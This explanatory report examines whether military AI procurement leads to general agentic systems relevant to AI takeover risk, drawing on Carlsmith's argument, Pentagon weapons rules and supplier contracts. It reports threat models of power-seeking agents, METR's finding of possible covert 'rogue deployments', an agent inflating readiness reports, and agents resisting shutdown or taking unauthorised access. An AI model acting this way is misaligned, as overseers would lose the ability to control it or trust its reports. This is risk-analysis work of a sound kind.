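# Whether military AI programs would build the general agentic systems behind takeover risk

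## What takeover risk requires of an AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to guide missiles, sort surveillance images, schedule repairs and, in the last few years, draft plans and write code. People who study the risks of AI worry about these uses for different reasons. A weapon may hit the wrong people. Opposing systems that react to each other within seconds may escalate a conflict, widening it or making it more violent, before anyone has decided to do so. The gravest worry, and the most disputed, is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human institutions against human wishes.

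Takeover has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it could. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a split between researchers who find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible and researchers who expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both groups are arguing about general agentic systems, which do not include weapons such as guided missiles, so the question about the military is whether its programs would build or buy general agentic systems.

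### Narrow systems, general models and agents

A narrow system is software or a machine for one bounded task. A missile interceptor is a military example. Radar detects an incoming warhead, software computes where the warhead will be some seconds later, and a guidance loop corrects the interceptor's flight until the two meet. Some interceptor batteries can run this whole sequence without anyone approving the individual shot, which makes them autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A targeting classifier does less. Engineers train it on labelled images to mark, say, tracked vehicles in drone video, and it produces only a label with a confidence score.

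A general model is an AI model trained on broad data (text, code, images) that can do many kinds of task. The most capable ones are called frontier models. A single model can translate an intercepted message, summarise a maintenance log and find a bug in a program, though nobody designed it specifically for those jobs.

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a general model, that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. For example, an officer might give a planning agent in an army headquarters the goal of getting a brigade across a river within two days. The agent splits the goal into smaller tasks, queries databases of bridges and fuel stocks, runs simulations, revises the plan if a bridge is down, and returns several options. What it can do next depends on its permissions, meaning the data, tools, networks and actions that its operators allow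 it to use. With broader permissions, it could send the movement orders itself.

*The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is the power to act without outside direction. Agency comes in degrees and increases with the complexity of the goal and the environment, with independent execution and with the ability to adapt. An interceptor therefore has a lot of autonomy but very little agency. Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomy, such as whether a machine should decide to kill, whereas worries about takeover are mostly about agency.

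Some real systems are hard to classify. Rickli and Knappe describe reports that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's general model Claude, in its war against Iran. Claude reportedly proposed hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. This put a general model in a targeting role, but the ranked list was still advice, and the model needed few permissions to produce it.

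### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims its developers and operators did not intend. It differs from ordinary error. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price. That system pursued the intended aim but made a mistake. A misaligned system competently does something unintended, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Carlsmith admits that the line between misalignment and error is not always deep or easy to draw.

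A classifier that labels a school bus as a missile launcher has made an error, whereas an agent that inflates military readiness figures because its training rewarded reports that looked good is pursuing the wrong goal.

Developers can produce such aims without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, collecting the coin and going to the spot earned the same reward, so nobody could have told which one the agent was pursuing.

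Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Defence officials also use the phrase in other ways. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found US defence documents that apply it to an adversary seizing a weapon, to stolen information and to near-misses in air combat. For AI, they sort cases by how much harm follows and how hard it is to interrupt. Their scale runs from a "deviation" that operators contain easily, through a bounded loss of control that they can end at great cost, to human extinction. Takeover belongs near the far end of that scale, though it need not mean extinction.

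Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. A software fault could leave operators unable to stop a system whose aims are fine, which Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. They also set aside passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they cannot realistically take them back. That could happen in a military headquarters, but the classic takeover argument concerns active loss of control, in which the system works against the people supervising it.

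### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's argument starts from the claim that more power over its surroundings will usually help an agent, whatever its goal. An agent told to keep a supply line open, for example, does better with a larger budget, more computing capacity and a login that nobody can revoke. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence, and it is why they expect some agents to seek power without being asked.

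A capable agent with the wrong objective might work against people trying to undo the damage it causes. This separates takeover risk from the usual damage that technology does. Nuclear contamination, for example, spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the clean-up. Carlsmith therefore identifies three properties of systems to which the argument could apply.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power today: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy. This matters because a weak system that sought power would fail, and people would correct it. Advanced capability does not require human-level ability at everything, so a system that was superb at hacking and mediocre elsewhere might qualify.

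Agentic planning means making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan this way, since power is useful only to a system that chooses its actions for their results. A thermostat does not plan in this sense, and neither does a model that writes a business plan on request, if it isn't choosing its words to achieve an objective of its own.

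Strategic awareness means that the system's model of the world is broad and accurate enough to represent what gaining or keeping power would lead to. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent people from turning it off. This requirement is separate from planning ability. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans extremely well but models only the game.

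Carlsmith chose the three as roughly necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. His later essay series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, adds that the agent must care about outcomes far enough in the future for a power grab to help bring them about. The agent must also have an incentive, meaning that its best power-seeking option looks better to it than its best ordinary option, given the odds of success, how bad failure would be and any aversion to the steps involved. Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the conditions on planning and motivation. He finds it much less clear that the incentive condition would be met, even by AI far beyond human ability.

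### A drone and a network agent

An operator might send a small attack drone with a target-recognition model towards an area. If jamming cuts the radio link, the onboard software can find a vehicle that matches its training images and steer into it.

The drone lacks advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. It may spot vehicles faster than any person can, but spotting vehicles is not one of the tasks that he says bring power, and the force of the warhead doesn't count towards this criterion. Whether the drone plans is less clear-cut. Carlsmith counts some self-driving cars as planners because they use a model of the road to choose what to do, so a drone that plots a course around a hill would probably qualify too.

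Like the cars, the drone clearly lacks strategic awareness. Its model of the world includes terrain, obstacles and the outlines of vehicles, but not operators, a budget or an off switch, so the software cannot work out that it could hit more targets if nobody could recall it. A drone that keeps flying after losing its link does so because engineers programmed that behaviour, though it may look as if it is defying its operator.

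A drone that does not seek power can still kill the wrong people, and ten thousand drones with the same fault can kill a great many. But the drones' fuel, warheads and number limit the harm, and they will not try to prevent a recall of the whole fleet. Carlsmith argues more generally that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to limit, because such systems have only the power people already gave them.

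Suppose a headquarters connects an agent built on a frontier model to its networks. The agent has a login and can read message traffic, run code, search databases and direct other software. It meets the planning condition because the headquarters wants it for planning. Strategic awareness takes little extra effort to get from a general model, since, as Carlsmith remarks, training on huge amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation. A military network adds information the internet lacks, such as who commands whom, which servers run the agent and who can cancel its access.

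That leaves advanced capability, which depends on the model and rises with each generation. Carlsmith's list of relevant skills includes hacking and military strategy. In 2021 he put the chance that systems with all three properties would become feasible by 2070 at about 65 percent. That forecast was soon out of date. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the strongest internal models at four large AI companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found it plausible that agents working inside those companies were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that operates without any person knowing of it.

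Carlsmith observes that several narrow components can together act as a planner: one program proposes plans, another predicts their results, a third checks them against the law, and a fourth assigns the sub-tasks. A military could assemble something similar from a classifier, a target-ranking tool and a route planner without any single part looking dangerous. Narrow weapons can also become tools of a general agent that has permission to direct them, so a drone that doesn't meet the requirements on its own may still matter to takeover risk.

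### Five questions

Many AI laws exempt military uses. Such a military exemption is a clause that removes military, defence or national security uses from the law's reach, so duties that bind a civilian operator may not bind an armed force with the same model. Whether the gap matters for takeover depends on five questions:

1. Do militaries obtain general models?
2. Do they run those models as agents with wide permissions?
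3. Are those agents misaligned?
4. Would anyone notice a misaligned agent and stop it in time?
5. Would civilian law, had it applied, have changed the result?

Each question matters only if the earlier answers point towards danger, meaning yes to the first three and no to the fourth. Carlsmith's case for worry has the same structure, with six premises that are each conditional on the earlier ones. With this kind of argument, people can easily win the debate about one premise and then mistakenly treat the whole matter as closed.

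If commanders want predictable weapons, as some claim, that is a reason to doubt that militaries will put agents with wide permissions in charge of weapons. It has little bearing on what a cyber unit or a logistics office will run, and none on whether the underlying model is misaligned. Likewise, strong evidence that frontier models are misaligned would not show a military route to takeover if armed forces used those models only to summarise documents. The evidence of misalignment is still contested. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems up to mid-2025 and called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, which they distinguish from a probability.

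The answers also vary between countries and between peace and war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, study civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers. They suggest that a long war could push a strained government to field less reliable systems, give them more access and overlook early signs of trouble. That pressure would affect the answers to the second, third and fourth questions together, so those answers are not independent. The paper also notes that militaries' preference for reliable systems would work against this, and that all of these effects require access to highly capable AI. It considers the mechanisms too speculative for even rough numbers.

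The first four questions are about whether a danger exists, and the last, on civilian law, is about whether the exemption contributes to it. Ending the exemption would not help much if a misaligned agent escaped from a military network in a country whose civilian law required only a published safety plan, or if the fault lay in a model whose developer had met every civilian duty before the sale. It would help if civilian law required a test or a limit on permissions that the armed force had skipped and that would have caught the problem.

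## How weapons rules and command responsibility favour narrow, predictable systems

Before a military fields a new weapon, someone has to write down what it is for, testers have to show that it does that job, and lawyers have to judge whether its use would be lawful. The commander who decides to use it in combat answers for the result. All of these people need to know in advance roughly what the weapon will do. This favours systems like missile interceptors, whose behaviour engineers can describe and check on a test range, over agents built on frontier models, because nobody can list what those agents might do.

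Weapons rules and command responsibility are the strongest reason to expect that armed forces will keep general agents away from weapons. They apply much less to the software in headquarters and offices. The United States is the best example because its Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, publishes its rules on autonomous weapons.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

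The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 version classifies weapons by what a person does between switching the weapon on and the strike. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and it counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and could override it.

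For example, a missile that an operator locks on to one tank is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to find any tank of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not.

These definitions do not depend on how general the software is. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and attack radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. A frontier model that only advised an operator would not meet it.

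The directive's best-known rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the conditions. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone over an empty desert for twenty minutes may have exercised enough judgment at launch, but over a city, someone might need to approve each strike.

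The rule is therefore weaker than a requirement to keep a human "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each attack. The directive's 2023 text contains no such requirement, although a Pentagon official claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". When the Pentagon released the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

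The directive requires senior review of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, mission or intended targets.

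Some weapons do not need the senior review but must still go through the testing and legal review that the directive requires of every weapon it covers. Other systems fall outside the directive.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Interceptor battery defending a staffed base while an operator watches | Yes | No |
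| Jammer that selects enemy equipment to disrupt | Yes | No |
| Drone that finds and strikes radars without an operator | Yes | Yes |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | No | No |
| Planning software that drafts strike options | Disputed | No, as long as a person selects the targets |

The exclusion of "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" takes up a single line, and the directive gives no reason for it.

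### From requirement to use

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square for one type of air-defence radar and destroys any it finds. A rival company offers the same aircraft controlled by an agent built on a frontier model. The commander would tell the agent to suppress enemy air defences in the area, and it would work out how.

The army can write a short requirement for the radar hunter, specifying the radar, the size of the area, the time in the air and the acceptable error rate. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to weapons, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. The agent is hard to describe this way because its selling point is finding methods nobody wrote down. If the army asked for a list of permitted methods, it would be buying a narrower system than the company was offering.

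Before formal development, the reviewers check that the design will keep each attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon cannot do that, it must stop or ask the operator. For the radar hunter, a timer and a map boundary would largely meet this requirement. Engineers could apply the same boundary to the agent, using ordinary software that blocks the release of the warhead outside that boundary. The software would not limit what the agent did through any other permissions, such as sending messages to neighbouring units.

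The agent would have most trouble with testing. The directive requires realistic trials against enemies who adapt, so testers would fly the radar hunter against decoys and jamming and count its mistakes. After each later software change, they must look for new "operating states" and test how the weapon behaves in them. They may also have to repeat trials of the whole system if there are changes to its "state transition matrix", a table of which states can follow which. A radar hunter might have eight states, such as search, track, attack and lost link, which makes 64 possible pairs, few enough for a team to check.

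The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, which is loose enough to include an agent. However, its instruction to test each new state makes sense only when there are few of them. An agent's status includes everything it has read so far. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, a message only twenty fragments long can take 10^100 forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to list, so testers have to try a sample, which may not resemble what the agent encounters on the battlefield.

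Lawyers review the weapon twice, once before development and more fully before fielding. The law of war forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A lawyer can apply those rules to the radar hunter because air-defence radars are military equipment and the warhead has a known size, though a radar parked beside a hospital is still a hard case. The agent could use an open-ended range of methods, so the lawyer would probably approve it only for a few named uses, making it a narrow system on paper.

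The review before fielding also requires evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For a target classifier, that can mean adding images and retraining. Retraining a large general model to correct one behaviour can change others, and the directive requires new tests after any change to confirm that critical safety features still work.

Once the weapon is in service, commanders must use it in line with its design, testing and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when troops may use force. The Pentagon official in the NOTUS report put responsibility for any AI tool on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If the radar-hunting weapon hits a bus, its commander can use the test results to show that the risk looked acceptable. A commander who had deployed the agent would have much less evidence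 to offer. Officers therefore have a personal reason to prefer the predictable weapon, even if the agent would do better on average.

Horowitz, who helped to write the rules and has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. His judgment about the military's incentives fits the steps above, but the rules leave some room for less narrow or predictable systems. Engineers could give a general model one confined job, such as recognising vehicles, while conventional code decided where and when the drone may fire. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which wars often create. The directive requires only "acceptable levels" of risk from unintended attacks, and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging targets.

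### The overdue revision and the Senate bill

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide.

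The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, *S. 4784* (2026), would put the human-judgment requirement into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and design systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

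According to Liang, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system would also have to send its controllers adequate monitoring data and record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These requirements make the old phrase more concrete, but only for the equipment. The bill still leaves open how much thought a person must give a strike, which NOTUS criticised.

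The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and Liang describes the rest of the text as largely supportive of AI agents, so the drafters were not trying to slow the Pentagon's use of AI.

The bill's future was uncertain in mid-September, when the House and Senate were about to start negotiating a joint text. The House had passed a different version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and a 50-46 vote had failed to bring the Senate's version to the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The House committee's draft had left more of the detail to the Pentagon. A statute would constrain the military more firmly than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

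### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software tracks objects and classifies them by how they fly. Its crew can approve each launch or let it fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both people aboard. The software had labelled the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, believed the label and fired in self-defence.

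A day later an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar that seemed to be targeting the aircraft. Nobody died. On 2 April another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

British investigators concluded that the Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, and that the battery lacked some of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust it. That approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more control.

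In the Tornado case a person approved the shot, so having a human in the loop was not enough to prevent the accident. The crew had too little time and too little reason to doubt the machine. The US Army kept the Patriot, including its automatic mode, and attention turned to when crews should trust it. One weapon in one war cannot establish a general rule, but the episode suggests that a fatal failure is more likely to narrow what a system may do than to end its use.

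The investigators could also identify two specific things to fix, a classification rule and a set of missing codes. If a general agent made the same mistake, they might find no single rule behind it. They could restrict the agent's permissions, but they would struggle to show that it would not make a similar mistake elsewhere.

The directive's definition of failure includes faulty interaction between people and machines, which fits the Tornado case well. But a new weapon like the Patriot would probably not need senior review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases against missile attack. It would still have to pass the ordinary tests and legal review.

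### Drones and the money

Spending is a rough guide to what the Pentagon wants. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon set up in late 2025, started with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal 2027 was about $54 billion, some 240 times as much. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the group as one of several programs that are moving fast to buy drones. It does not separate spending on aircraft from spending on software, so its figures don't give the exact share of each. The $54 billion is also only a request, though the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names drone technology among the areas where the committee wants to add funds.

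The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar focus. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and compared cheap drones to the English longbows that beat armoured French troops at Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo dated 30 November, under which the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. The memo defines the mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning the "cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. The milestones Vincent lists concern robotics careers, buying powers and talks with Congress, and none mentions general models.

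A new command of this kind needs legislation. The Senate committee's bill would create one called the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which Breaking Defense (2026) described in a headline as a command for drones. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers instead.

On the public evidence, nearly all of this effort concerns drones, which supports the view that the military is investing mainly in large numbers of fairly simple machines. But the budget is a poor measure of how far general agents have spread, because software licences cost little compared with fleets of aircraft. A headquarters could give an agent broad access to its networks for less than the price of a few fighter jets, and the purchase would barely change the totals.

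Large drone fleets may also increase the demand for agents. CSIS reports that Ukraine and Russia typically need three to six people to get one small piloted drone to its target, and argues that only software can reduce that number. The software would combine sensor feeds, keep drones from colliding, assign them tasks and eventually choose targets and weapons. CSIS wants the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to build this software, which suggests that buying drones has come first so far.

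The drones themselves would still lack what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. Software that directs thousands of drones would need much more information about units, networks and chains of command. Ordinary scheduling code might do much of this work without any general model. If the military used an agent instead, it would be much closer to the kind of system that takeover arguments are about.

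### What the rules leave out

Directive 3000.09 governs the selection and engagement of targets, so it places few or no limits on a system that never selects one, even if that system is highly general, plans over long periods and holds wide permissions. The most obvious gap is cyber operations, where an agent would use hacking, which Carlsmith counts among the skills that bring power.

Planning software is harder to classify. CSIS argues that the directive's definition already covers software that picks targets and sends drones to strike them, because it depends on the human's role rather than the system's form. In practice, it says, people still apply the category to the drone or missile that carries out the strike. It wants the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets, even one that exists only as software. Just Security finds it unclear how to classify products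 sold for "agentic warfare". Scale AI uses that term for AI that would "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions".

The directive does not settle whether planning software counts as part of a weapon, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems but leaves the definition of a weapon system to a separate Pentagon dictionary. Even if planning software did count, the senior review would often not apply. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to operators and ranking the targets they have selected, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. An agent that proposed hundreds of targets for an officer to approve could fit that definition. It would then need testing and legal review, but not the signatures of three senior officials.

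The House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill tries to address this gap by making the Pentagon set guidelines for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calling this a "big change". He worries that an AI system may consider the same factors as the many specialists who check each other's work in ordinary planning, but without anyone being able to see how it reached its answer.

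Early in the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school that their data listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS connects the strike with scrutiny of AI in targeting, though outdated data could mislead human planners just as easily.

Extending the rules to planning agents would also require new kinds of test. Testers can check whether a drone hit the right radar, but two good staff officers may plan the same river crossing differently, and both plans may work. To test a planning agent, testers would have to compare many of its plans with those of experienced staff across many exercises, including some with missing or false reports. The results would hold only for the permissions the agent had during testing, because an agent that can send orders poses different risks from one that can only read message traffic, even if both use the same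 model.

Ordinary trials can also miss misalignment. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot would have passed every test in which the coin was there. Directive 3000.09 does require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which gives them a reason to look further. It also applies a principle that the Pentagon must be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, which is the closest it comes to addressing loss of control. But testing an off switch shows only whether the mechanism works, and testers would need separate trials to learn whether an agent would try to avoid being switched off. The directive's approval criteria cover unintended attacks and interference by outsiders, but not whether a system tries to gain access that nobody gave it.

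CSIS recommends building evaluation into the software from the start and trying out autonomous systems in training exercises, where mistakes do less harm. It says this should start now because Russia is learning from systems it already uses in Ukraine. The Senate committee's bill has one section on security standards for the Pentagon's agents and another on an "ecosystem" for using agents "at scale and speed". The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational test office more work checking autonomous weapons, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

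## Where militaries get general models

An army that wants software to read orders, search databases and direct other programs has to build it on a general model. No armed force has announced training its own frontier model. Armed forces buy access from the commercial laboratories that train such models, and the American military's main suppliers have been OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic.

Militaries do obtain general models, which answers the first of the five questions. How they obtain them affects the answers to the other four, because at each stage of supply a different party can inspect, change or switch off the model.

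### From the laboratory to a classified network

A laboratory first trains a general model to predict text, code and images from an enormous collection of them. It then rewards the model for good answers, which teaches it to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse some requests. If a model picks up aims that nobody intended, it probably does so during this training, before the military uses it. The agent that kept going to the coin's old spot also acquired its habit in training. Laboratories train these models mainly for civilian customers, so any civilian law on training still applies when an armed force later buys the model.

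The military then buys access. In July 2025, the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). More detail came out a year later, when a news site sued for the contract papers and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to provide their best language models and to build prototypes for logistics, intelligence, automated decisions and "warfighting".

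The contracts cover much more than a software licence. The Pentagon may give the laboratories test data and briefings on its missions. The laboratories advise on AI strategy and tell officials how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Both sides planned "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The laboratories also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting.

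Next the model has to reach military networks, which the Pentagon grades by the sensitivity of their data. Impact Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 covers data classified as secret. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals covering levels 6 and 7 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies train frontier models, while others mainly sell chips or computing.

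A laboratory can normally scan its customers' traffic for misuse, but on a classified network it sees only what the contract and its employees' security clearances allow. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which the model stays in the cloud and never runs on a drone or other device. OpenAI operates its own safeguards, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and employees with clearances work alongside the military. The company says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits.

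Outsiders cannot check much of that. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, though the government had not yet released their classified-network contracts.

The military or its contractors may then adapt the model. The simplest method is to supply documents with each request, without changing the model. According to The Decoder's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models on classified networks could until now only read secret data in this way. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train separate military versions on secret data, after a first test with unclassified data. This would put the secrets into the model itself, and further training can also change behaviour that the laboratory tested before release.

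Adapting a model for military use can also mean making it refuse less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract included a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the clause came from an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the final contract omits it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation a few hours later. The clause is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but poor evidence that OpenAI agreed.

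The model becomes an agent only at the last step, when operators give it tools and permissions. Ordinary offices already do this through GenAI.mil, the portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 for about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The Department of War reported in May 2026 that 1.3 million people had used the portal and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. The portal started with Google's Gemini, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok cleared for data up to Impact Level 5 joined on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

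An official with access to GenAI.mil described a much less capable system in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It had no programming interface for connecting to other software and could not see the official's inbox. "I can't build agents," the official said, adding that a private Claude subscription did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

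The word "agent" probably means different things in the two accounts. Many of the hundreds of thousands of agents are likely chatbots set up for one chore, such as filling in travel forms. The agents that matter for takeover risk act through tools, and this official's version had almost none. We can infer little from its limits about classified networks, where the Pentagon runs different software.

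### The memo of 9 January 2026

In the Department of War's (2026) strategy memo of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to lead the way. One was GenAI.mil, and another, Agent Network, was to develop agents for battle management. Hegseth also set rules for how the Pentagon buys and fields AI, four of which affect the supply of general models.

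The first is a deadline. Hegseth wrote that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and told CDAO to arrange for suppliers' newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release. Speed of delivery becomes a primary criterion in choosing what to buy. The 30 days must cover security approval, connection to military data and any testing. The laboratory will already have tested the model, but mostly for civilian uses. A month is hardly enough time to compare a planning agent's work with that of experienced staff over many exercises, and a supplier that asked for longer would look worse in the next competition.

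Hegseth defends the deadline by arguing that the models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". That is a fair point, since an outdated model with known weaknesses is also a risk. But nobody has yet found a new model's weaknesses, and the memo sets no minimum period for looking for them.

The contract terms matter more for the legal gap. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The phrase means the military may use the product for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own policies forbid it. Where an AI law exempts military uses, the law permits a great deal. A supplier's terms of service could have filled some of that gap, for instance by forbidding unsupervised use on certain networks, but the new language prevents this.

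Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracts, hiring and data sharing. Read literally, the board's power could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute. The Senate's plan to write the human-judgment rule into law would prevent the board from waiving it. Few statutory rules cover headquarters software, so the board could waive almost all the requirements that apply to it.

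In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define "alignment". People who work on AI safety naturally take it to mean the match between a system's aims and its developers' intentions, but the sentence sits in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among offices. On either reading, the memo would make it hard for an official to delay a deployment because a model behaved strangely in tests.

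### What NSPM-11 asks for

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, also ordered the overdue update of Directive 3000.09. It outranks Hegseth's memo and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Both documents call for fast adoption, and NSPM-11 gives agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. The aim is to give the national security workforce models as capable as those the public can buy, "closing the capability gap" between the two.

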